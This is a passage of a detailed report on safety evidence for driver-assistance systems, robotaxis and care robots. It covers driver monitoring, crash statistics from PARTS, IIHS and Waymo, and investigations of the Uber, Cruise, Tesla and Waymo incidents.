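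A driver who intervenes that often gets constant reminders of the system's limits. If the system made a thousandth as many errors, someone who drove for an hour a day would need to intervene about once every six months. That driver would have little practice at taking over and little reason to expect the next error.

Evidence suggests that drivers pay less attention when using assistance systems. The UK government's research review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, found less attention and situational awareness with level 2 systems than in manual driving. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a study by Dunn and colleagues in which experienced users were almost twice as likely to be distracted with assistance on as when driving manually. Some of that difference may arise because drivers switch the system on when they want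 to use their phone. But that is a less likely explanation for another finding ETSC cites, by Reagan and colleagues, that drivers became more likely to disengage from driving the longer they had used assistance.

Still, an improved system can be safer even if the driver supervises it less well. The number of uncorrected errors is the number the system makes multiplied by the share the driver misses. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and the driver misses 2% of them, leaving two uncorrected. If an update halves the errors but the driver now misses 5%, 2.5 remain, which is worse than before. If the update cuts the errors to ten, only 1.5 remain even if the driver misses 15%. After each update, a developer therefore needs to measure both how many errors the software makes and what share of them the driver misses.

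### What driver monitoring achieves

Early monitoring systems checked only for hands on the wheel. In a study by the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 14 people new to partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot relied on a steering-wheel sensor at the time. The institute concluded that drivers quickly learn to get around the limits set by partial automation (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*).

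Newer systems use infrared cameras to follow the driver's head and eyes. The European Union has required a distraction warning in newly registered cars and vans since 7 July 2026, according to *Europe Requires Cameras in Cars To Monitor Drivers* (Tuccille, 2026), an opinion piece that objects to the cameras as surveillance. Warnings only help drivers who leave them on, and Tuccille cites a British survey of over 1,500 drivers in which 54% had switched off at least one of five assistance features. That figure isn't specific to attention cameras.

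Warnings also take time. Under the 2024 text of UNECE's Regulation 171, a level 2 car may wait until the driver has looked away for 5 seconds before giving a first warning, and another 3 seconds before giving a stronger one. At 30 m/s, the car travels 240 metres in those 8 seconds. Looking back at the road for 0.2 seconds can count as renewed attention, although manufacturers must deal with repeated short glances away.

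The best evidence for using cameras to monitor drivers in this dispute comes from a project that the German carmakers' association, VDA, commissioned from the engineering company fka, with universities in Aachen and Munich. The researchers ran a field test around Munich and four simulator studies, and surveyed experienced users. VDA's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023) concludes that drivers whose gaze was monitored watched the road at least as well with hands-free systems as with hands-on ones, and did not take longer to intervene at the system's limits.

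This appears to contradict the 8.5 seconds that Hussain and colleagues measured, but the comparisons differ. The project compared hands-free driving, monitored by a gaze camera, with hands-on driving, monitored by a check that the hands were on the wheel. The camera's benefit could have offset the disadvantage of taking the hands off the wheel. Regulation 171 already requires hands-on systems to monitor gaze, so the more useful comparison would now be between hands-on and hands-free driving with a gaze camera in both cars.

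Steering design may also matter. Some cars switch off the assistance when the driver steers, while others let the driver make small corrections within the lane. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, an IIHS survey of owners, found that those whose cars allowed corrections were 40–48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. People do not always do what they say in surveys, but being able to make corrections without switching off the assistance gives them a reason to keep hold of the wheel.

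### The dispute over hands-free assistance

In June 2026 the UN forum adopted a further series of amendments to Regulation 171, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that the amendments allow a level 2 car to start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take both hands off the wheel during the manoeuvre on motorways, but must keep their hands on the wheel on other roads.

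ETSC, the road safety council, objects that the driver remains legally responsible while having less and less to do. ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) argues that at roundabouts, junctions and pedestrian crossings, drivers have little chance to override a manoeuvre unless their foot is already on the brake. It adds that gaze checks do not detect mind-wandering. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the improved driver monitoring but warned that the new freedoms might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

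The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for use in the Netherlands, and other EU countries can choose to recognise that approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objects that the system appears to go beyond even the new amendments. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warns that EU-wide approval could bring hands-off driving to cities and rural roads.

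RDW replies that continuous, strict monitoring of the driver makes the system at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. By June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system on board, and RDW reported no relevant incidents. RDW also requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual yearly ones. RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* responds to critics who cite American investigations that the American and European versions are not comparable. It adds that BMW and Ford already have approvals for hands-off motorway driving.

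RDW's testing is substantial, but it does not settle whether drivers will rely on the system too much. The Dutch total is only about 600 kilometres per car, too little to show how owners will behave once they are used to the system. In *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), a letter to transport ministers, ETSC asks for evidence from months of ordinary use. ETSC accepts that monitoring can reduce over-reliance but says there is no evidence yet that monitoring eliminates it.

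The two sides also use different benchmarks. ETSC wants the system compared with an attentive driver whose car has automatic emergency braking, and a system can be as safe as other assistance systems without being safer than that driver. EU member states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

### Stopping a care robot

A person being lifted or fed by a robot may be unable to complete any of the four steps of a takeover, unlike a driver, who sits within reach of the controls and has passed a driving test. Some patients cannot feel that they are trapped, a resident with dementia may have forgotten what the stop button does, and someone who understands the situation may be unable to speak or reach the button.

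Stefanakos and colleagues describe MammoBot, a prototype that supports patients during mammograms. The patient or the radiographer can halt its arms by voice or through a control. The motors then stop, but the system keeps sensing, so the session can resume under supervision. Separate hardware stops cut the motors directly.

The planned procedure also reduces how often anyone has to call for a stop. Besides the posture check, the arms need the radiographer's approval before they move, and the radiographer checks that the patient agrees before any large change of position. If an approval is missing, the robot waits, which protects patients who cannot call out. Once the arms are moving, these approvals no longer help, and the radiographer has to recognise distress. During an X-ray, they would have to do so from a distance.

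That procedure has at least one member of staff for one robot. A nursing home would save more labour if one carer could watch several, but calls for help would then overlap. If each of N robots needs help for a fraction p of the time, and their problems are independent, the chance that at least one other robot also needs the carer at a given moment is

1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)

In the feeding trials by Nanavati and colleagues, researchers stepped in four times per meal on average. If a meal lasts 40 minutes and each problem takes a minute to fix, a robot needs help 10% of the time (p = 0.1). If robots fail independently, the chance that at least one other robot needs help while an operator is busy with the first is 19% with three robots in total, 41% with six and 61% with ten. A network failure would be worse, because every robot could need help at once.

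This calculation leaves out the time a carer takes to notice a problem and walk to the room. Takeover times from driving experiments don't apply to a carer who is washing another resident two doors away. A feeding robot that can put down the fork and wait ten minutes needs less supervision than a robot holding a person in a sling, even if both call for help equally often. The number of robots one carer can safely watch therefore depends on how long each robot can keep its user safe without help.

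## Injury and crash records of systems in use

Crash records cover years of ordinary use by people who may be tired, drunk or mistaken about what their car can do. Experiments on supervision last only minutes or weeks, and the participants know that someone is watching. Crash records also include situations that nobody thought to test, as often as they really occur. But these records exist only after release, and interpreting a crash count requires an estimate of how many crashes would have happened without the system.

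### Automatic emergency braking

The largest comparison comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and the American regulator NHTSA share data. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched the equipment records of 98 million vehicles from nine makers with police reports from 16 states.

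The analysts did not know how far each car had travelled, so they used crashes in which another car hit it from behind as a measure of exposure. Emergency braking should stop a car from hitting the one ahead, but should have little effect on whether the car behind hits it. Suppose equipped cars hit the car ahead in A crashes and took a hit from behind in B, and the figures for unequipped cars are C and D. Then

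reduction = 1 − (A/B) / (C/D)

If unequipped cars hit the car ahead 1,000 times and are hit from behind 1,000 times, while equipped cars hit the car ahead 300 times and are hit from behind 600 times, the reduction is 50%. The analysts also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. The table gives their results with 95% confidence intervals.

| System and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
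|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking: hitting the car ahead | 49% (48–50) | 55% (54–57) | 42% (36–47) |
| Pedestrian braking: hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 9% (4–13), injury crashes only | 8% (2–13) | 10% (2–18) |
| Lane keeping: leaving the road | 5% (3–7) | 9% (5–13) | Not significant |
| Lane keeping and centring: leaving the road | 4% (1–7) | 11% (5–16) | 12% (1–21) |

Emergency braking prevents a smaller share of the worst crashes than of all crashes, which PARTS attributes partly to high speeds and impaired drivers. The share of all crashes it prevents rose from 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 to 52% in those from 2021–2023.

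Automatic braking is much less effective for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars. The records don't show why, since police reports contain little about what the driver could see or how the pedestrian moved. The records also don't separate camera-only systems from those that add radar, so they cannot show how much a learned detector contributes to either result.

The method can overstate the benefit of emergency braking. If the system makes cars stop more abruptly, other drivers may hit them from behind more often, which inflates the measure of exposure. A system that prevented 45% of crashes into the car ahead but caused 10% more hits from behind would appear to prevent 50%. This error appears to be small. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, a study that used each vehicle's actual mileage found a reduction of 50%, compared with 48% by the older method.

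Studies of single manufacturers show similar results. GM (2026) reports that a University of Michigan study of about 12 million of its vehicles found significant reductions in crashes and injuries. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports that insurance claims fell by up to 39% for Mazdas with several systems. The average claim became more expensive, partly because sensors are expensive to replace and partly because the systems had prevented many of the cheap, low-speed crashes. Looking only at the average claim could therefore lead an insurer to conclude wrongly that the systems made crashes worse.

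Emergency braking also helps less in some conditions than it does overall. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examines 495,253 crashes in which a car hit the one ahead. Cars with emergency braking made up a larger share than usual of these crashes on wintry surfaces, on bends and among older drivers. Cars with pedestrian braking were similarly overrepresented in crashes involving people aged 15 to 19 outside the car. These patterns give engineers something to investigate but don't prove a defect, because owners of equipped cars might drive more in snow, for example. Developers would find such patterns on a test track only if they already suspected them.

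### Continuous steering and speed assistance

A level 2 system steers and controls speed for long stretches, whereas emergency braking acts for a second or two. In *Convenience or safety system*, Cicchino (2024) examined whether level 2 systems prevent crashes beyond those that emergency braking and lane keeping already prevent. The IIHS study covered Nissan Rogues from 2017–2019 and BMWs from 2013–2017, and estimated their mileage from odometer readings. The table gives the crash rate of cars with level 2 assistance divided by that of similar cars with only the relevant crash-avoidance system. A value below 1 means the cars with level 2 assistance had a lower crash rate.

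| Cars and type of crash | Motorways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan: hitting the car ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan: leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW: leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Cars with Nissan's system had a quarter fewer crashes on motorways, but something other than the system probably made them safer. The difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Better headlights may have contributed, since the gap in lane departures was widest after dark. People who pay extra for the system may also drive differently.

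Reductions in insurance claims can also be hard to attribute to a single system. BMWs with emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and those that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, had 25% fewer. Cicchino found that the second group also had a better braking system, which used a camera as well as radar, so the extra reduction may not be due to cruise control. Adding continuous steering brought no further reduction.

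IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature, like power windows or heated seats. The later PARTS results leave some doubt about this. Across all crashes, cars with both lane centring and lane keeping showed no measurable benefit over cars with lane keeping alone, but only the cars with centring had a statistically significant reduction in serious and fatal crashes. The confidence interval for that reduction extends almost to zero.

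Driver assistance may show no overall benefit because it prevents some crashes while inattentive drivers cause as many others. It may also be off too often to matter. In a Volvo trial that Cicchino cites, drivers used the system for only 8–20% of their motorway miles on average, depending on the version. In 28% of GM cars with the hands-free Super Cruise system, drivers never used it.

About 6% of American crashes reported to the police in 2021 were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstate motorways. If drivers used assistance for half of their miles there, even a perfect system could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking would have prevented some of those anyway. Both systems in the study were early designs, so the results don't show how well current ones perform.

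### Why makers' mileage figures mislead

A carmaker can make its system look safer by comparing the miles its customers drive per crash with assistance on to a national average. The largest distortion comes from the type of road. In 2021, American interstates accounted for 26% of all miles driven but only 10% of crashes, so their crash rate was 38% of the average for all roads. A system that had no effect on safety, but that people used only on interstates, would appear to prevent 62% of crashes. Cicchino cites a study by Goodall (2024) that adjusted Tesla's figures for motorway driving and found crash rates with and without Autopilot closer together than Tesla had reported.

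Assisted and manual driving also differ in their drivers and cars. People use assistance less on bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road, so more of those miles count as manual driving. PARTS corrects for the lower crash rate of new cars from 2020 onwards, but a comparison with the whole national fleet does not.

A maker also decides which collisions count as crashes. If it counts only those that set off an airbag and compares them with every crash in police records, its cars will look safer even if they are identical to other cars. A fair comparison needs to use the same threshold for both groups and, as under Regulation 171, include crashes that happen just after the system stops steering.

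### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to switch the system off. *Safety Impact*, published by Waymo, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. The cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rate as exact.

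| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance therefore cannot explain the difference. Whether the human figures are right is a separate matter, and no confidence interval covers it.

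Waymo built the benchmark from police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It included only passenger vehicles and left out motorways, where its mileage is still small. Since busy districts have more crashes, it weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo's robotaxis drive there.

The comparison also depends on whether the human rate counts crashes or crashed cars. If two human-driven cars travel 100 miles each and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those cars, but comparing it with the rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as bad.

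Human drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report all of its own. Waymo therefore raised the human injury rate to 3.77 per million miles. Its own rate was 0.67, which is 82% lower. The correction comes from national estimates and may not be accurate for every city, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74%. The airbag figures use no correction and also show an 82% reduction.

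The benchmark is the average driver, whereas the UN rules use a competent and careful driver. Waymo explains that a separate crash rate for unimpaired drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But to do better than Waymo's cars, a careful driver would need to have fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver.

### Independent checks

The most thorough outside check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), dealt with the reporting problem by removing minor incidents from the driverless figures rather than adding unreported crashes to the human ones. The IIHS researchers read operators' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. After they excluded cases such as crashes in car parks, 736 incidents remained,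 of which 22% met or possibly met that standard.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Because there were so few crashes, the reduction has an uncertainty range of roughly 59% to 75% from chance alone. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

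The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though based on little mileage. Waymo claims a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but for injury crashes and over a longer period. Teoh and colleagues also used averages for whole urban areas, which would make Waymo's cars look worse if they spent more time in crowded districts than the average driver. The two San Francisco results are compatible, but they show how much a figure for one city depends on the benchmark.

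Operators of other driverless cars do not publish enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. Crashes while turning across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes each had a share of driverless-car crashes less than 60% as large as their share of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the car ahead about once for every eight times another car hit them from behind, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

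Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. This counts against one possible explanation for the ratio above, that robotaxis brake abruptly and cause other drivers to hit them. Still, rear-end crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the 48% reduction in injuries from them is one of Waymo's smallest improvements.

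Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes serious enough to compare, against 66% of the human-driven ones. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having no one aboard does prevent injuries, but it is not evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the airbag figures improved by as much as the injury figures.

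Both outside studies rely on descriptions that the operators wrote. Jang used a language model to sort these descriptions, but the model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the contact points showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. Jang attributed this to how the operators had framed the events, and based the rear-end result on the reports' coded fields instead.

Insurance claims come from a different source, the people who suffer the damage, and they have a reason to report it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

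According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million driverless miles. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against people driving recent models with modern assistance systems, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the difference. Waymo collaborated on the study, however, so it is not fully independent.

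### Deaths, new software and new places

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports up to December 2024. This is weak evidence, since at the 2013 US death rate, average American drivers would have about a 58% chance of covering 50 million miles without a death. Waymo cites simulations of past fatal crashes in which its software avoided most of the collisions, but these tests are not part of its record.

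The 271 million miles combine many versions of the software. Waymo says that separating them would leave too little data on each, and that recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown. But the cumulative rate changes too slowly for a company to rely on it to detect a bad update. If a new version tripled the injury rate for a million miles, it would add between one and two crashes to the 183, and the overall rate would rise from about 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles.

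Waymo's record also applies only to the places where its cars have driven and the support they have had. Its cities get little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. Remote staff can advise a car in a confusing situation, so the figures reflect the performance of the cars and staff together.

### Care robots

Nothing comparable to these crash records exists for care robots. The best observational evidence comes from Japan, where the government has subsidised robots in nursing homes, and it mostly concerns staffing and quality of care.

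*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) compares Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots with those that did not, over time. Adoption was associated with more staff and better retention, especially among care workers on flexible contracts. Homes with robots also used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure sores. One plausible reason for the lower use of restraints is that bed sensors, which the study counts as monitoring robots, alert staff when a resident gets up, so staff feel less need to restrain residents.

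These findings are associations, and a well-run home may be more likely both to buy robots and to avoid restraints. The findings also provide little evidence about the risk of physical contact, because a sensor under a mattress does not lift anyone.

James Wright's *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes a Japanese nursing home's trial of three robots. Staff gave up on the lifting robot within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and it suited only a few residents. The other two, a robotic seal and a humanoid that led exercises, needed staff to watch or help. One home cannot represent a country, but Wright's observations show that purchase records can include robots that a home owns but does not use.

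Injury counts are hard to interpret without usage figures, because a robot cannot injure anyone while it is not being used. Suppose 100 lifting robots each do 20 transfers a day for a year, and another 100 do the same for three days before staff put them in storage. Neither group injures anyone. The first group completes 730,000 transfers, enough to show with 95% confidence that injuries happen less than once in about 240,000 transfers. The second completes 6,000, enough to show only that they happen less than once in 2,000. Annual injuries per robot are zero for both groups, which hides this difference.

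No public register appears to record care-robot injuries together with hours of use or number of transfers. Authorities collect reports of injuries from medical devices, but nobody can calculate an injury rate from those reports without a record of use. A useful register would need the robot's log of each transfer, the robot's software version, and any injury or near miss that staff noticed, including cases where a carer stepped in before the resident fell.

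## Accidents, recalls and investigations

Crash rates show how often a system fails but rarely why. Investigators can reconstruct a single accident from the machine's logs, sometimes to within a hundredth of a second. Recall records also include cases in which nobody was hurt, because American manufacturers must report safety defects even if they haven't caused a crash. For an automated car, the remedy is usually a software update or a limit on where it may drive.

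### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. A Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system approached at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified the woman.

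| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
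| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. Those positions would have shown, under any classification, that she was walking across the road.

The software could increase its braking by 5 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s². Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. It was roughly 47 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at that point would have left just enough room to stop. By the time the software detected the emergency, the car had about 23 metres left.

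The car still did not brake, because Uber had built in a one-second delay to guard against false alarms and expected the operator to take over if the danger was real. The system did not alert her when the delay began. By the time it ended, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow the car gently in that situation, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car struck the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

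Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, and it relied on the operator to pay attention. The company had reason to doubt both assumptions. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules through occasional video checks. Yet in autumn 2017 it had cut the crew from two people to one, and it disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and attributed several contributing causes to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

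Uber resumed road testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, Volvo's braking switched on and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, accounted for people crossing the road anywhere and braked without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The result supports the investigators' explanation, but it comes from the one scenario the engineers knew they had to fix. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require anyone testing such systems on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment.

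### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. It finally stopped because the software detected a wheel slipping, though it had not recognised that someone was underneath. The manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

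According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found three technical errors. The car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. It classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after one. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout the dragging, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

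The car was designed to pull over as a fallback, to get a damaged car out of traffic. Its designers relied on the collision detector to identify when moving would be dangerous, and the car did not wait for a person to check. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and saw what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have needed their permission to move. Exponent found no broken hardware or software, so the failure was a functional insufficiency.

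The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which wrote the other report for Cruise, stressed that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. Koopman accepts this but replies that a robotaxi has to cope with dangers other people create. The robotaxi had tracked the woman as she stood in the Nissan's path, but its software did not account for a possible collision between her and the Nissan. If the robotaxi had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would not have touched her. Cruise staff thought it was unrealistic to expect the car to track her through such an impact.

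That defence is reasonable for the first collision but not for the dragging. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on, which doesn't require predicting where a person will land. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. This is a reason for caution about the emphasis on the other driver, but less of a reason to doubt the technical admissions, since they damaged the company that paid for the investigation.

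California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the state gave was the company's failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

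### Tesla's supervised system

NHTSA has two inquiries into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a level 2 system that the driver must supervise. One concerns crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded that inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency had identified nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that injured someone.

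In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the run-time visibility monitor either failed to detect poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records included more crashes of this kind, in which the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It added the monitor to warn drivers when visibility was too poor for the cameras. The warning helps only if it leaves drivers time to react, and drivers in takeover experiments needed almost three seconds on average. If the monitor relies on the same cameras, detecting poor visibility is also harder than it would be with an independent sensor, because a washed-out image of a lorry can resemble a bright, empty road.

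Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. A companion notice, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), records Tesla's later statement that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the effect of glare. Even if that is right, glare is only one of the reduced-visibility conditions in question.

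On 2 July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including the time between an obstruction appearing, the software recognizing it and the driver being warned. It also requested material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". In the letter, NHTSA still describes the defect as alleged and says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that they needed to intervene.

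The other inquiry, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the inquiry covered 2.9 million cars and that complaints had risen from 58 to 62 by early December 2025. Some of the cars hit other vehicles and injured people. Many of the drivers in accidents said they had received no warning. Tesla replies that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. NHTSA gave the company until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions.

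A system that mistakes a red light for green, or misjudges which lane it is in, gives no warning, so the driver has to notice the error. Better fog detection would not help with such errors on a clear day.

### Waymo and closed motorway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into planned motorway roadworks. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Moving into an empty lane is normally a good way to avoid a hazard, but people may be working in a lane closed off by cones.

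Waymo took its cars off motorways, updated the software on 3,871 of them and began returning to motorways on 25 June. The new version was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight and slow the car if it might have entered them. Waymo also expanded what remote staff could do to help.

The problem came back, with eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars entered roadworks on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

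California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended motorway rides in every city where it offered them, though it continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. On 19 November the company filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars. At the end of the month it still had no final remedy, so the cars stayed off motorways.

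According to Waymo, none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury. But they show how a fleet can repeat one mistake. If one car misreads a row of cones, others running the same software probably will too, whereas another human driver may not make the same mistake. The 13 cases described in the first recall happened on only three days, seven of them on 18 May.

A second recall filed on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a robotaxi followed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

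### School buses and floods

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature to keep robotaxis from obstructing buses, which had not caused this behaviour before. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way and moved it to clear the bus's path.

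The developers had assumed that the older feature would keep behaving as before. Testing the new predictions for accuracy might not have revealed the problem, because it arose from how another part of the software used them. Waymo noticed the first case through its own monitoring in September and released a fix in November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

Waymo's update may not have been enough. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The query is meant to establish whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. In one case in Austin, a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has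 received no citations since March 2026.

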